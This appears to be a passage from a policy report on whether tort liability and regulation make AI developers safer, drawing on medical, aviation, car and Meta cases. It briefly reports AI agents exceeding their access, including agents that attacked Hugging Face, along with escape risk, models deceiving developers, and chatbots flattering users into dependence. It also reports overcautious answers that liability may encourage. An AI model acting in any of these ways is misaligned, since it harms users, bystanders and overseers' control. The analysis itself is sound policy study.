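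A developer that markets itself as safety-conscious has more to lose if it is caught neglecting safety. Anthropic has marketed itself this way from the start, and its revenue shows that a company can do so and still succeed commercially. Safety may not explain that revenue, however, because many customers choose its models for programming.

Economists since Klein and Leffler (1981) have argued that the extra profit a trusted seller earns keeps it honest. Suppose customers' trust is worth $1 billion a year to a developer, which could save $300 million a year by secretly cutting safety work, but customers would leave for good once they found out. Even if it kept the savings forever, a developer that discounts future profits at 10% a year would come out ahead only if it could hide the cuts for about 13 years. That is a strong incentive to stay honest about failures that customers would notice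 sooner. But a developer that believes the next few years will decide who wins the AI race might discount future profits at 50% a year, and then three years of secrecy would be enough. Cuts to its work on rare catastrophes could stay hidden for much longer, because in most years no catastrophe would expose them.

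## What other industries show about liability and safety

Nobody has measured whether the threat of lawsuits makes AI companies safer. Measuring this requires a change in the law that raises or lowers liability for some companies but not others, followed by several years of accident data. Legislatures have made such changes for doctors and aircraft makers. Economists compare the trend in accidents where the law changed with the trend over the same years where it did not. If injuries rose 20% in the states that cut liability and 5% elsewhere, they would attribute about 15 percentage points of the rise to the new law. The results are less consistent than the theory predicts.

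### Hospitals after a cut in liability

Between 2003 and 2005, Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas capped what malpractice victims could recover for pain and suffering. *The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) compared hospitals there with hospitals in 26 states that adopted no cap in that period, using 22 indicators of preventable harm, such as objects left inside patients after surgery. It estimated that harm rose 16% after the caps, while malpractice payouts per physician fell 31%, according to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022).

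The theory predicts a response in that direction, but this one is surprisingly large for such a weak incentive. Nora Freeman Engstrom, a law professor who reviewed an early draft for Jotwell in 2015, notes that only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and that one in six valid claims earns nothing. Negligent doctors therefore face a successful claim for fewer than 2% of the patients they injure, and Shavell's rule would set damages at about sixty times the harm to make up for it. Insurance pays most of those claims, and the premium usually doesn't depend on the doctor's own record. Doctors may still respond because insurance doesn't cover everything they lose. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, mention stress, lost time and damage to reputation.

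Only five states adopted caps, so something else that changed in those states could have caused the rise, as Zabinski and Black concede. The indicators also come from billing records, which miss many injuries. But the rise appeared across most indicators and states, and it was gradual, as one would expect if hospitals slowly became less careful about safety.

Active-duty members of the US armed forces cannot sue for malpractice when military doctors treat them on a base. Their families can, and so can service members treated at civilian hospitals. Frakes and Gruber (2019), in *Defensive Medicine*, compared these groups and also studied what happened when base hospitals closed and patients had to go elsewhere. NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018) reports that patients who could not sue received about 5% less inpatient care and 22% less diagnostic testing, with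 no evidence of worse outcomes. However, service members are healthier than most patients, and military doctors are more likely to be on a salary, so the doctors may have less reason to order tests anyway.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Neither Frakes and Gruber, whose measures of quality included deaths and readmissions, nor Zabinski and Black found a rise in deaths. Liability may prevent some mistakes that hurt patients without killing them, and lead doctors to order tests that protect the doctor more than the patient. A chatbot that answers every question about a headache by recommending a doctor may likewise protect its developer more than the user.

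Most other studies find little effect. Courtemanche and Garuccio reviewed more than 100 findings and concluded that caps on pain-and-suffering awards generally did not make patients worse off. A hospital association paid for the review, but Courtemanche and Garuccio include the unfavourable results and warn that a study can find no effect just because its estimates are imprecise. Needleman raises the same problem with a 2020 review by Mello and colleagues, which covered 37 studies and found that most showed no significant link between liability and quality of care. He points out that in all but one of the studies of tort reform, the estimates were consistent with worse care after liability fell.

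The standard of care courts apply may affect safety more than the size of the damages they award. Malpractice law has traditionally judged doctors by what other doctors do, which gives a doctor little reason to be more careful than the rest of the profession. Courtemanche and Garuccio describe a study by Frakes and Jena, who looked at states that changed this standard. Where care had been poor, a more demanding standard reduced injuries to mothers and preventable complications, but it made no detectable difference where care was already good. If courts judge AI developers by common industry practice, liability may likewise improve the worst developers more than the best.

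How the law divides damages among several defendants also seems to matter. Under joint and several liability, a victim can collect the whole award from any one of them. Courtemanche and Garuccio report that limits on this rule led to better childbirth outcomes in six findings and no change in three. One plausible reason is that a careless doctor can no longer count on a rich hospital to pay. A stove shop that expected its AI supplier to pay for a fire would likewise have less reason to be careful. But limiting the rule would leave the neighbour with less if the shop ran out of money.

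### Aircraft makers freed from old claims

Small aeroplanes can fly for half a century, and American manufacturers could once be sued over any they had built. In 1994 Congress ended their product liability for small aircraft more than 18 years old, about two thirds of the fleet at the time. In *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, Helland and Tabarrok (2012) used the cutoff to compare accidents among older and younger planes before and after the law.

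The probability of an accident fell by about 13.6%, according to Tabarrok's own summary, Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013). He and Helland explain the drop as moral hazard among pilots and owners, who took more care once they could no longer sue the manufacturer. They retired old planes sooner, flew less at night, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans.

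Helland and Tabarrok estimated the drop at about 11% in their 2008 draft and checked the result in several ways. Planes that turned 18 in later years showed almost the same decline. When they pretended that the law had passed in 1987, the effect disappeared. The evidence on behaviour is weaker, because the survey data on flying time were coarse and the fall in hours flown was not statistically significant in their preferred estimate.

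The study doesn't measure whether liability makes manufacturers careful. Helland and Tabarrok chose this law partly because a manufacturer can't redesign a plane it sold 18 years ago, which let them isolate the effect on users. That effect matters for AI only when users can control the danger. Someone who couldn't recover money lost by an AI banking agent might check her statements more often. A suicidal teenager is much less able to protect himself, and a bystander who never used the product can do almost nothing.

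Nelson and Drews (2008), in *Strict Product Liability and Safety*, found another way liability may have made flying more dangerous. Manufacturers' liability expenses rose by 775% between 1976 and 1986, and sales of new small aircraft fell by 90%. People kept flying old planes, which Nelson and Drews estimate raised the accident rate by 25% to 35% between 1981 and 2000. Others built their own planes, which crash more often. Lawsuits probably don't explain the whole collapse in sales, since there was also a deep recession and very high interest rates in the early 1980s. But AI users have risky substitutes too, and if liability makes hosted chatbots expensive or more restrictive, some people will switch to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed.

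Rubin and Shepherd (2007) compared accidental deaths not involving motor vehicles across states that limited tort suits at different times between 1981 and 2000, and associated the reforms with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs made medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people took more care. But reforms that let courts take account of a victim's insurance payments were associated with more deaths. The estimate is hard to rely on because states that limit lawsuits may differ in other ways, and many things besides tort law affect how often people fall or drown.

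### Cars, and what lawyers find

Several places replaced lawsuits over car crashes with no-fault insurance in the 1970s, so careless drivers were less likely to be sued. Engstrom reports that some studies of New Zealand and Quebec found a marked rise in road deaths, while studies comparing American states found none. New Zealand and Quebec abolished more of the right to sue, which could explain the difference, but with only two such places, other causes are hard to rule out.

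*The Role of Private Litigation in the Automotive Recall Process* (Reynolds, 2017) compared vehicle recalls that followed private suits with other recalls, without relying on any change in the law. According to *Litigation's Safety Role* (2019), from the Center for Justice & Democracy, which campaigns for the right to sue, recalls that followed suits were four times larger on average, and most involved more dangerous defects. The comparison is flawed because lawyers prefer large, dangerous defects, which pay best, and regulators might have found the same defects without the suits.

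Individual cases are more persuasive. One of the recalls Reynolds examined involved General Motors ignition switches that could slip out of position, shut off the engine and disable the airbags. The parents of a woman killed in a crash sued, and an engineer working for their lawyer found that the company had redesigned the switch without changing the part number. General Motors began recalling the cars in 2014, about a decade after its engineers first noticed the fault.

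A federal agency oversees car recalls and can order them, so a defect uncovered in one lawsuit can lead to a recall that protects drivers who never sued. Without an AI statute, a lawyer who finds a dangerous flaw in a model has no equivalent agency to report it to, though she could go to a newspaper or a state attorney general. A developer that agrees to fix the flaw can act much faster than a carmaker because it can replace a hosted model for every user overnight. It can't replace copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

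### What liability adds to regulation

Polinsky and Shavell argued in 2010 that product liability is probably not worth its cost for many widely sold products. A company whose product injures customers will lose sales, and safety regulations often apply anyway, so liability may add little. Studies of several such products had found no significant improvement in safety from liability. Many victims also have insurance that pays for their injuries, and lawsuits are an expensive way to pay them again.

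Goldberg and Zipursky (2010) replied in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law* that the evidence is too thin to show that liability adds nothing, and that insurance leaves many losses unpaid. They also argued that Polinsky and Shavell's calculation omits much of the purpose of tort law, which is to let an injured person hold a wrongdoer to account. Polinsky and Shavell objected that their critics had exaggerated their position, saying they were sceptical of liability for certain products but had not called for abolishing it for all of them.

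Goldberg and Zipursky make the stronger argument about the evidence. Product liability usually applies to a whole industry at once, which leaves economists few good comparisons, so it could easily have an effect on safety that no one has detected. Polinsky and Shavell's point about cost is harder to answer. Holding someone to account has value, but that is not evidence of how careful companies will be.

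Polinsky and Shavell's argument also depends on having a regulator. They say that liability may be desirable where regulation and market forces are weak, and Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of general-purpose models "anemic". Someone could therefore accept their argument about toasters and still support liability for AI agents. Weak regulation makes liability more valuable, but liability could still be too weak to make deployers take enough care.

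The other studies are also of limited use here because they cover regulated industries. American states license doctors, and federal agencies set safety rules for aircraft and cars. The research therefore measures what liability adds to regulation, or what happens when a legislature reduces liability. None of these studies shows how careful doctors or manufacturers would be if lawsuits and reputation were the only pressures on them.

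### Social media and the Meta settlement

The lawsuits over teenagers' use of social media are a closer parallel, because they began before the United States had many laws on how companies may design these products. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. TechSpot's *Meta agrees to pay up to $18 billion to end trial* (2026) reports that the states accused Meta of designing infinite scroll, push notifications and recommendation algorithms to keep children using its apps as long as possible.

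Meta settled the states' lawsuit over social media addiction on August 26, 2026, in the middle of a jury trial in a federal court in California. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had been expected to testify (Associated Press, *Meta reaches $17B settlement with states in landmark trial*, 2026). The Associated Press and CBS News (*Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion*, 2026) put the settlement at $17 billion, while Holt (*Meta will pay up to $18 billion to settle states' lawsuit*, 2026) puts it at up to $18 billion.

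Meta also agreed to change Instagram and Facebook, according to ABC News' *Meta settles with states in landmark social media addiction trial* (2026). Holt reports that Meta called on YouTube and TikTok to join it in setting time limits for teenagers, probably because a teenager who reaches the limit on Instagram can open TikTok. The settlement binds only Meta, so Meta may lose users to competitors that don't make the same changes.

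The states got a result less than three years after suing, but the products were much older than the suit. Instagram launched in 2010, so someone who joined at 13 in its first year was about 29 when Meta settled.

The $17 billion payment is large even for Meta, equal to a little over three months of its 2024 profit of about $62 billion. It would have looked much smaller when the company was designing its apps. Discounted at 10% a year, $17 billion due in 2026 was worth about $6.6 billion in 2016. If executives had then thought there was a one in five chance of ever having to pay, the expected cost would have been $1.3 billion. A company could easily expect to earn more than that by keeping teenagers on its apps for longer.

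The settlement is good evidence that general law can make one of the world's richest companies pay a large sum and change its products. It is weaker evidence about tort, because the plaintiffs were states relying mainly on consumer protection and children's privacy law, and an injured teenager could not have brought the case. ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026) says that Meta still faces other litigation over young people's mental health. By the time of the settlement, several American states had also passed laws on children's use of social media, and Australia had barred under-16s from having accounts since December 2025. Meta may have preferred to agree on limits before more governments imposed them.

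State attorneys general are already using the same approach against AI. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the settlement may have encouraged the eight states that sued OpenAI in October 2026. Those states describe ChatGPT's flattery and imitation of emotion as ways of making users dependent, much as the earlier suit against Meta described infinite scroll. They also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent, as in the Meta case.

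### Which of these industries AI resembles

The entries in the table are rough judgments about typical cases.

| Setting | How long a design lasts | How easily a victim can trace the harm | Size of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital care | Years | Fairly easily from records, though sick patients may get worse anyway | Usually one patient |
| Small aircraft | Decades | Easily, because federal officials investigate crashes | A few people per crash |
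| Cars | Several years | Fairly easily once similar crashes reveal a pattern | A few people per crash, but many crashes per defect |
| Social media | Features change often, but the basic design has lasted over a decade | With difficulty, since depression has many causes | Varies widely, across millions of users |
| General-purpose AI | Months | Fairly easily with a chat log, but with difficulty for open-weight models or harm visible only in statistics | From one burnt flat to a catastrophe |

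Social media is the closest match for companion chatbots and other consumer AI products. Both have millions of users, many of them young, and the alleged injuries also occur in people who don't use the products. Individual victims may find it easier to sue over a chatbot, because the log records what it told them. But companies replace AI models much faster than social media features. Meta was still using infinite scroll when it settled, so the states could demand changes to the product they had complained about. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o before any of the suits over it reached a jury.

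Malpractice is the best comparison for a chatbot that gives medical or personal advice. Both leave a record, and in both the victim may already have been ill. The hospital studies suggest that liability would reduce some errors but also encourage overcautious answers. However, a negligent doctor injures one patient at a time, while a fault in a model can affect everyone who asks a similar question. In this way a model is more like a car with a defective switch, and a single well-funded lawsuit could reveal a danger to millions of people.

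The small-aircraft industry has the least in common with AI. Its manufacturers had to worry about designs that stayed in use for decades, while few AI models stay in use for even two years. The best study of small aircraft concerns trained pilots who knew the risks, and few people who use a chatbot can judge its dangers that well.

None of these industries poses a risk like that of an AI agent escaping and attacking strangers' computers. Cyberattacks change about as quickly as that risk and are as hard to trace, and cyber insurers have struggled with both problems. The nearest precedent for losses larger than any company could pay is nuclear power, where Congress never relied on liability alone. Studies of doctors and pilots can't show how a developer would respond to a risk of that size, because even the worst malpractice case or plane crash costs a tiny fraction as much.

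## What a statute adds, and what it costs

Hospitals, aircraft makers and carmakers answer to regulators as well as to courts, and the largest AI developers are starting to. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on the most advanced ("frontier") models. These laws focus on transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers of general-purpose models. Congress has passed no comparable law, but *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three serious bills. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

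| Law or bill | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report serious incidents | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same, with incident reports due within 72 hours | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, duties for general-purpose models | Test the most capable models, reduce their risks, report incidents | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
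| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent evaluation, without binding federal safety standards | Federal bill |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release | Federal bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; binding safety standards | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep the ability to shut a system down | Federal bill |

Any federal bill that Congress has not passed by early January 2027, when its term ends, will lapse unless someone introduces it again.

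Shavell found that liability and regulation usually work best together, but how much a statute adds depends on which weakness in liability it corrects.

### Testing and disclosure before anyone sues

A developer that fears only lawsuits may be better off not studying its model, since the results could help a plaintiff. A statute can require the study anyway. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. SB 53 requires less. A developer with more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow its own plan for managing catastrophic risks, and must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model.

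A duty to test or take precautions does little if the penalty for breaching it is small. The earlier developer with $5 billion in assets chose the basic safety regime, and moving to the comprehensive one would cost it another $145 million after its own savings. If a statute required the comprehensive regime but carried SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, the developer would ignore it. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. If the developer had $10 billion in revenue, the maximum fine would be $300 million, and it would comply if it thought the chance of paying that fine was above about 48%. Regulators can also impose the fine before a catastrophe bankrupts the company.

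Disclosure rules have gaps too. SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but it requires a report on a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. An agent that breaks into a database and hurts nobody may fall outside both provisions. OpenAI could therefore have lawfully left unreported many of the 80 incidents it allegedly acknowledged to California's investigators. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act also want mandatory incident reports, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). This requirement would add most if it covered near misses, since they leave nobody with damages to claim.

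A legislature can also change how courts treat test results. Van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a law under which investigating and documenting a risk counts as evidence of care. In the earlier testing example, that rule could cut the developer's expected cost if it runs the study from $4.9 million to $1.4 million. The expected cost if it doesn't is $3 million, so the rule could lead the developer to run the study.

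### A standard that courts can borrow

Van der Merwe and colleagues explain that if a company breaks a safety statute and causes the kind of harm the statute aims to prevent, courts often treat the violation as strong or even conclusive evidence of carelessness. This could make it worthwhile to bring claims that would otherwise cost too much. The hypothetical family lost $50,000 on average by suing, and its main expense was the $250,000 needed to prove breach. If showing that the company had broken a clear rule cost only $50,000, the family would gain $150,000 on average.

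However, a statute helps only if it covers the injury. SB 53 covers catastrophes, which it defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It would do little for the neighbour with the burnt wall. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, is more useful to bereaved families. It requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts, and it lets people injured by a violation sue. Another California law that took effect the same month bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

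The AI LEAD Act, which two senators introduced in September 2025, would apply product liability law to AI systems, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee summary. It would let private plaintiffs and attorneys general sue developers over defective designs and missing warnings. OpenAI could then no longer avoid product liability by calling ChatGPT a service.

Even a nonbinding agreement may supply a standard. The Trump administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). Its September accord with frontier developers is voluntary, but *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the parties have since set a December 31 deadline for hiring outside safety auditors. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*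 (Stan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX as the companies involved and reports January dates for control standards and board reviews. Courts also look at industry practice, so a developer that promised an audit and never got one would have trouble persuading a jury that it had been careful. But the plaintiff would still have to prove that an audit would have prevented the injury.

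### Insurance as a condition of release

Legislators have rarely required AI companies to carry insurance. California makes companies that test self-driving cars show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance for operators of high-risk AI, but the European Commission left it out of the liability directive it proposed two years later. SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU's duties for general-purpose models do not require insurance, and Hashim and colleagues mention no such requirement in the three main federal bills.

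Weil wants the required insurance cover to rise with a model's dangerous capabilities. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up the money instead. This is close to a licensing system run by insurers, and it would favour rich developers. Trout expects nobody would sell more than $500 million of catastrophe cover today. A law requiring $10 billion would therefore stop most start-ups, while Anthropic could set the money aside from its cash.

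### Stopping a deployment

Courts can order a company to stop doing something dangerous, but only after somebody sues, and the Hugging Face attack lasted only two and a half days. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. SB 53 grants no such power. New York's legislature voted to ban the release of any frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban.

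President Trump's executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary pre-release review of models, without authority to approve or block them, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The main federal bills go much further. Hashim and colleagues describe the MONITOR Act as a full licensing regime. The SAFE AI Act would let the Commerce Secretary block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous, and let a federal testing body limit how fast companies increase their models' capabilities, which no ordinary damages claim could do.

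The AI Kill Switch Act would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut them down once they are in use, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) adds that the Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies. Such an order could work well for a hosted model but not for downloaded copies of an open-weight one.

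### What regulators get wrong

Companies know far more than regulators about how their models work. Weil uses this gap to argue that detailed rules are either unnecessary or error-prone. If a precaution is clearly worth its cost, a developer that expects to pay for its accidents will take it anyway. If the case is closer, regulators have to estimate the risk, the cost of compliance and the lost innovation, and they will make some rules too strict and others too lax. The first half of this argument holds only for harms that developers expect to pay for. A cheap and obvious precaution may still lose the company money if the harm it prevents is theft by an agent, injuries that show up only in statistics, or a disaster that would bankrupt the developer.

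Rules also go out of date. Hashim and colleagues think the biggest problem with the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months, although emergency orders would be available almost at once. By comparison, GPT-4o spent only 21 months in ChatGPT. SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, and that threshold will miss dangerous models if better methods let developers build them with less computing power. In tort cases, courts can consider each new accident on its merits, but they are also slow, and two years of suits over chatbots have not produced a verdict.

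Compliance costs weigh most on small companies. A $5 million yearly audit would take 0.05% of revenue at a company earning $10 billion and 25% at one earning $20 million. Legislators usually respond by exempting smaller developers or asking less of them. The original FRONTIER Act, for example, set duties according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). This protects competition, but small developers also have the least to lose in a lawsuit, so exempting them can leave the companies that liability deters least unregulated too.

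A regulator may also come to serve the industry. In October 2026 *Politico* published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argues that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made a dangerous release even harder to stop legally. The episode shows a company trying to shape the rules, not a captured regulator, and stronger bills have appeared since. Van der Merwe and colleagues think tort law is less vulnerable because companies would have to influence many courts in many states. They add that industries have long persuaded legislatures to limit tort law.

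Licensing also gives officials a reason to delay models too long. Officials who approve a model that then hurts people will get the blame, but the patients or customers whom a delayed model would have helped may never know it, and no lawsuit would reveal their loss. Weil cites nuclear power, where he thinks regulation almost entirely stifled development of a technology that has proved much safer than coal.

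### Tort at the centre, or private rules

Weil starts from the fact that AI developers impose risks on people who have no say in them. For carbon emissions, economists usually recommend a tax, because the damage from each ton is fairly predictable but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular power station. He thinks officials would struggle to estimate how much risk a given AI decision adds, but victims can often trace an injury to a system and its developer. Damages would then serve the same purpose as a tax, but developers would pay only for accidents that happen.

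His best argument is that strictly liable developers gain more from finding new safety methods than developers who are liable only for negligence. Regulators can make companies adopt known precautions but are poorly placed to make them look for new ones.

Weil does not think liability is enough to handle every risk. He would accept some prescriptive rules, along with government help, to protect models from foreign intelligence services, which a private company may be unable to keep out no matter how much liability it faces. He also notes that developers can move to countries with weaker liability, and that a treaty on enforcing foreign judgments would help but may not be feasible. Developers could also avoid many safety regulations by moving.

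Dean Ball wants private bodies to play a larger role in governing AI. In his Hyperdimensional essay, he considers letting an organisation like FINRA, which regulates American securities brokers, set technical standards for AI. Developers that met the standards would get immunity from suits or firm limits on their liability. In a more experimental version, AI systems would negotiate a contract for each commercial use of an agent and price its risks. The developer would pay under the contract and be immune from tort claims.

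This would suit a bank and its AI supplier, because both can read the contract and bargain over it. It would suit the camping-stove shop's neighbour less, because she would lose her right to sue and get whatever the contract provided for bystanders. Ball would let lawmakers set minimum terms, and the neighbour's protection would depend almost entirely on those terms. He does not expect contracts to deal with catastrophes, and he accepts that liability alone gives companies only a weak reason to prevent them.

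### Why Ramakrishnan changed his mind

In September 2024 Ramakrishnan published an opinion article in *The Wall Street Journal*, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI". It appeared five days before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that relied partly on liability. Ramakrishnan wanted to build on tort law instead of adopting detailed regulation, which he argued might be premature because AI safety was poorly understood and highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged.

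By 2026 Ramakrishnan had concluded that liability alone is "not only inadequate but in certain respects perverse". He considers it inadequate for harms larger than a developer could pay for, and perverse because it discourages developers from studying risks and can tempt a failing developer to race ahead. He now thinks regulation that applies before harm occurs is urgently necessary.

His views did not shift steadily in one direction. Four months before the newspaper article, he had joined van der Merwe and colleagues in ranking regulation above tort law. That earlier article already mentioned insolvency and the fear of creating evidence. The main change was in AI itself. In a footnote, Ramakrishnan quotes his 2024 argument and says understanding of AI safety is still poor but dangerous capabilities are now emerging. The Hugging Face attack, which came soon afterwards, supports his view.

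Weil proposes punitive damages in smaller cases to address insolvency, but the Constitution probably limits them to far less than his proposal requires.

Weil's scheme would have a less certain effect on deliberate ignorance. In the earlier testing example, the safety study saved the developer money as long as the users whom retraining failed to protect would win fewer than 42% of their suits. If courts added punitive damages of nine times the compensation, whether or not the developer had run the study, that threshold would rise to 58%, because leaving the fault in place would cost the developer much more. The scheme could therefore encourage testing. However, juries would base the awards on an estimate of catastrophic risk, and much of the evidence for a high estimate would come from the developer's own research, so a developer that had done none might pay less.

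Ramakrishnan considers a more direct fix, in which a developer that loses a lawsuit pays extra if it failed to look for such harms, hire outside investigators or use a precaution that a comparable developer used. But the penalty would apply only to developers that somebody had successfully sued.

He has a partial answer to Weil's point that regulators don't know how to make AI safe. He wants the law to require developers to investigate their risks, and to give independent parties the power to check that they do so competently. An auditor who doesn't know how to fix a fault can still notice that a company skipped the test that would have found it. But the auditor needs to know which tests matter, and much of that expertise is inside the companies.

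Both now want legislation, but they disagree about whether the statute should mainly make developers pay more for harm or mainly require preventive work. The first approach has much to recommend it for injuries that developers can pay for and victims can trace. Ramakrishnan has the better argument about catastrophes and dangers that only the developer can discover.

### Statutes that weaken liability

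A company that complies with a safety regulation can normally still be found negligent. A legislature can change that by offering a safe harbour, which is immunity for companies that meet a specified standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" for accepting outside audits and disclosing more. A company has less reason to refuse an audit if it can't be sued over what the auditor finds.

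The effect on safety depends on who takes the offer. The table uses the earlier catastrophe example under strict liability and assumes that adopting the $50 million advanced regime gives complete immunity.

| Developer's assets | Choice without the safe harbour | Choice with it | Change in society's expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | Basic regime | Advanced regime | Falls from $2.01 billion to $1.05 billion |
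| $200 billion | Comprehensive regime | Advanced regime | Rises from $0.4 billion to $1.05 billion |

The safe harbour leads a developer that could not pay for a catastrophe it caused to take more care, but it leads a richer developer to take less. Van der Merwe and colleagues similarly argue that immunity could freeze safety practices at the level the statute requires while people are still learning what works.

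Some proposals would grant developers immunity without requiring much in return. The Fulcrum describes a federal framework under which developers would not be responsible when a third party misused their tools, and Congress would avoid imposing open-ended liability. Such a law could end the suits against OpenAI over the Florida State University shooting, leaving the victims with claims against the gunman, who probably can't pay.

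Congress can also preempt, or override, state law. A draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026 would have done so for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It covered state laws on AI development and would also have required audits of the leading developers twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected the draft within hours. The political mood has since changed, and Hashim and colleagues note that none of the three main bills in December would override stronger state laws.

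Preempting AI statutes is different from preempting tort law, but a badly drafted bill can do both. The Trump America AI Act, a Senate discussion draft from March 2026, would override certain state AI rules and give developers and deployers a duty to prevent foreseeable harm. Its savings clause, which preserves other law, may leave considerable room for general state law, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026). Ball's draft statute would set uniform federal rules for developers but keep state common law and consumer protection.

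A savings clause does not always preserve tort claims. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a woman injured in a crash argued that her car should have had an airbag. Under the federal statute's savings clause, meeting safety standards did not exempt a carmaker from common-law liability. The Supreme Court still blocked her claim, because regulators had deliberately let manufacturers choose among several kinds of restraint. If a federal agency gave AI developers a similar choice of safety measures, a developer could argue that no jury may find its choice negligent.

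Other proposals would strengthen liability. Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, which might give a company in Hugging Face's position the claim it probably lacks under current tort law.

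The choice of defendant matters in these bills too. The Future of Life Institute's strict-liability bill would hold developers that released a model's weights responsible for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, but it exempts deployers. The exemption is reasonable for a shop that can't inspect the model it uses, but less reasonable for a power company that connects an agent to its control systems without a way to shut the agent off. The power company would have less reason to install a shutoff unless deployers could still be sued for ordinary negligence.
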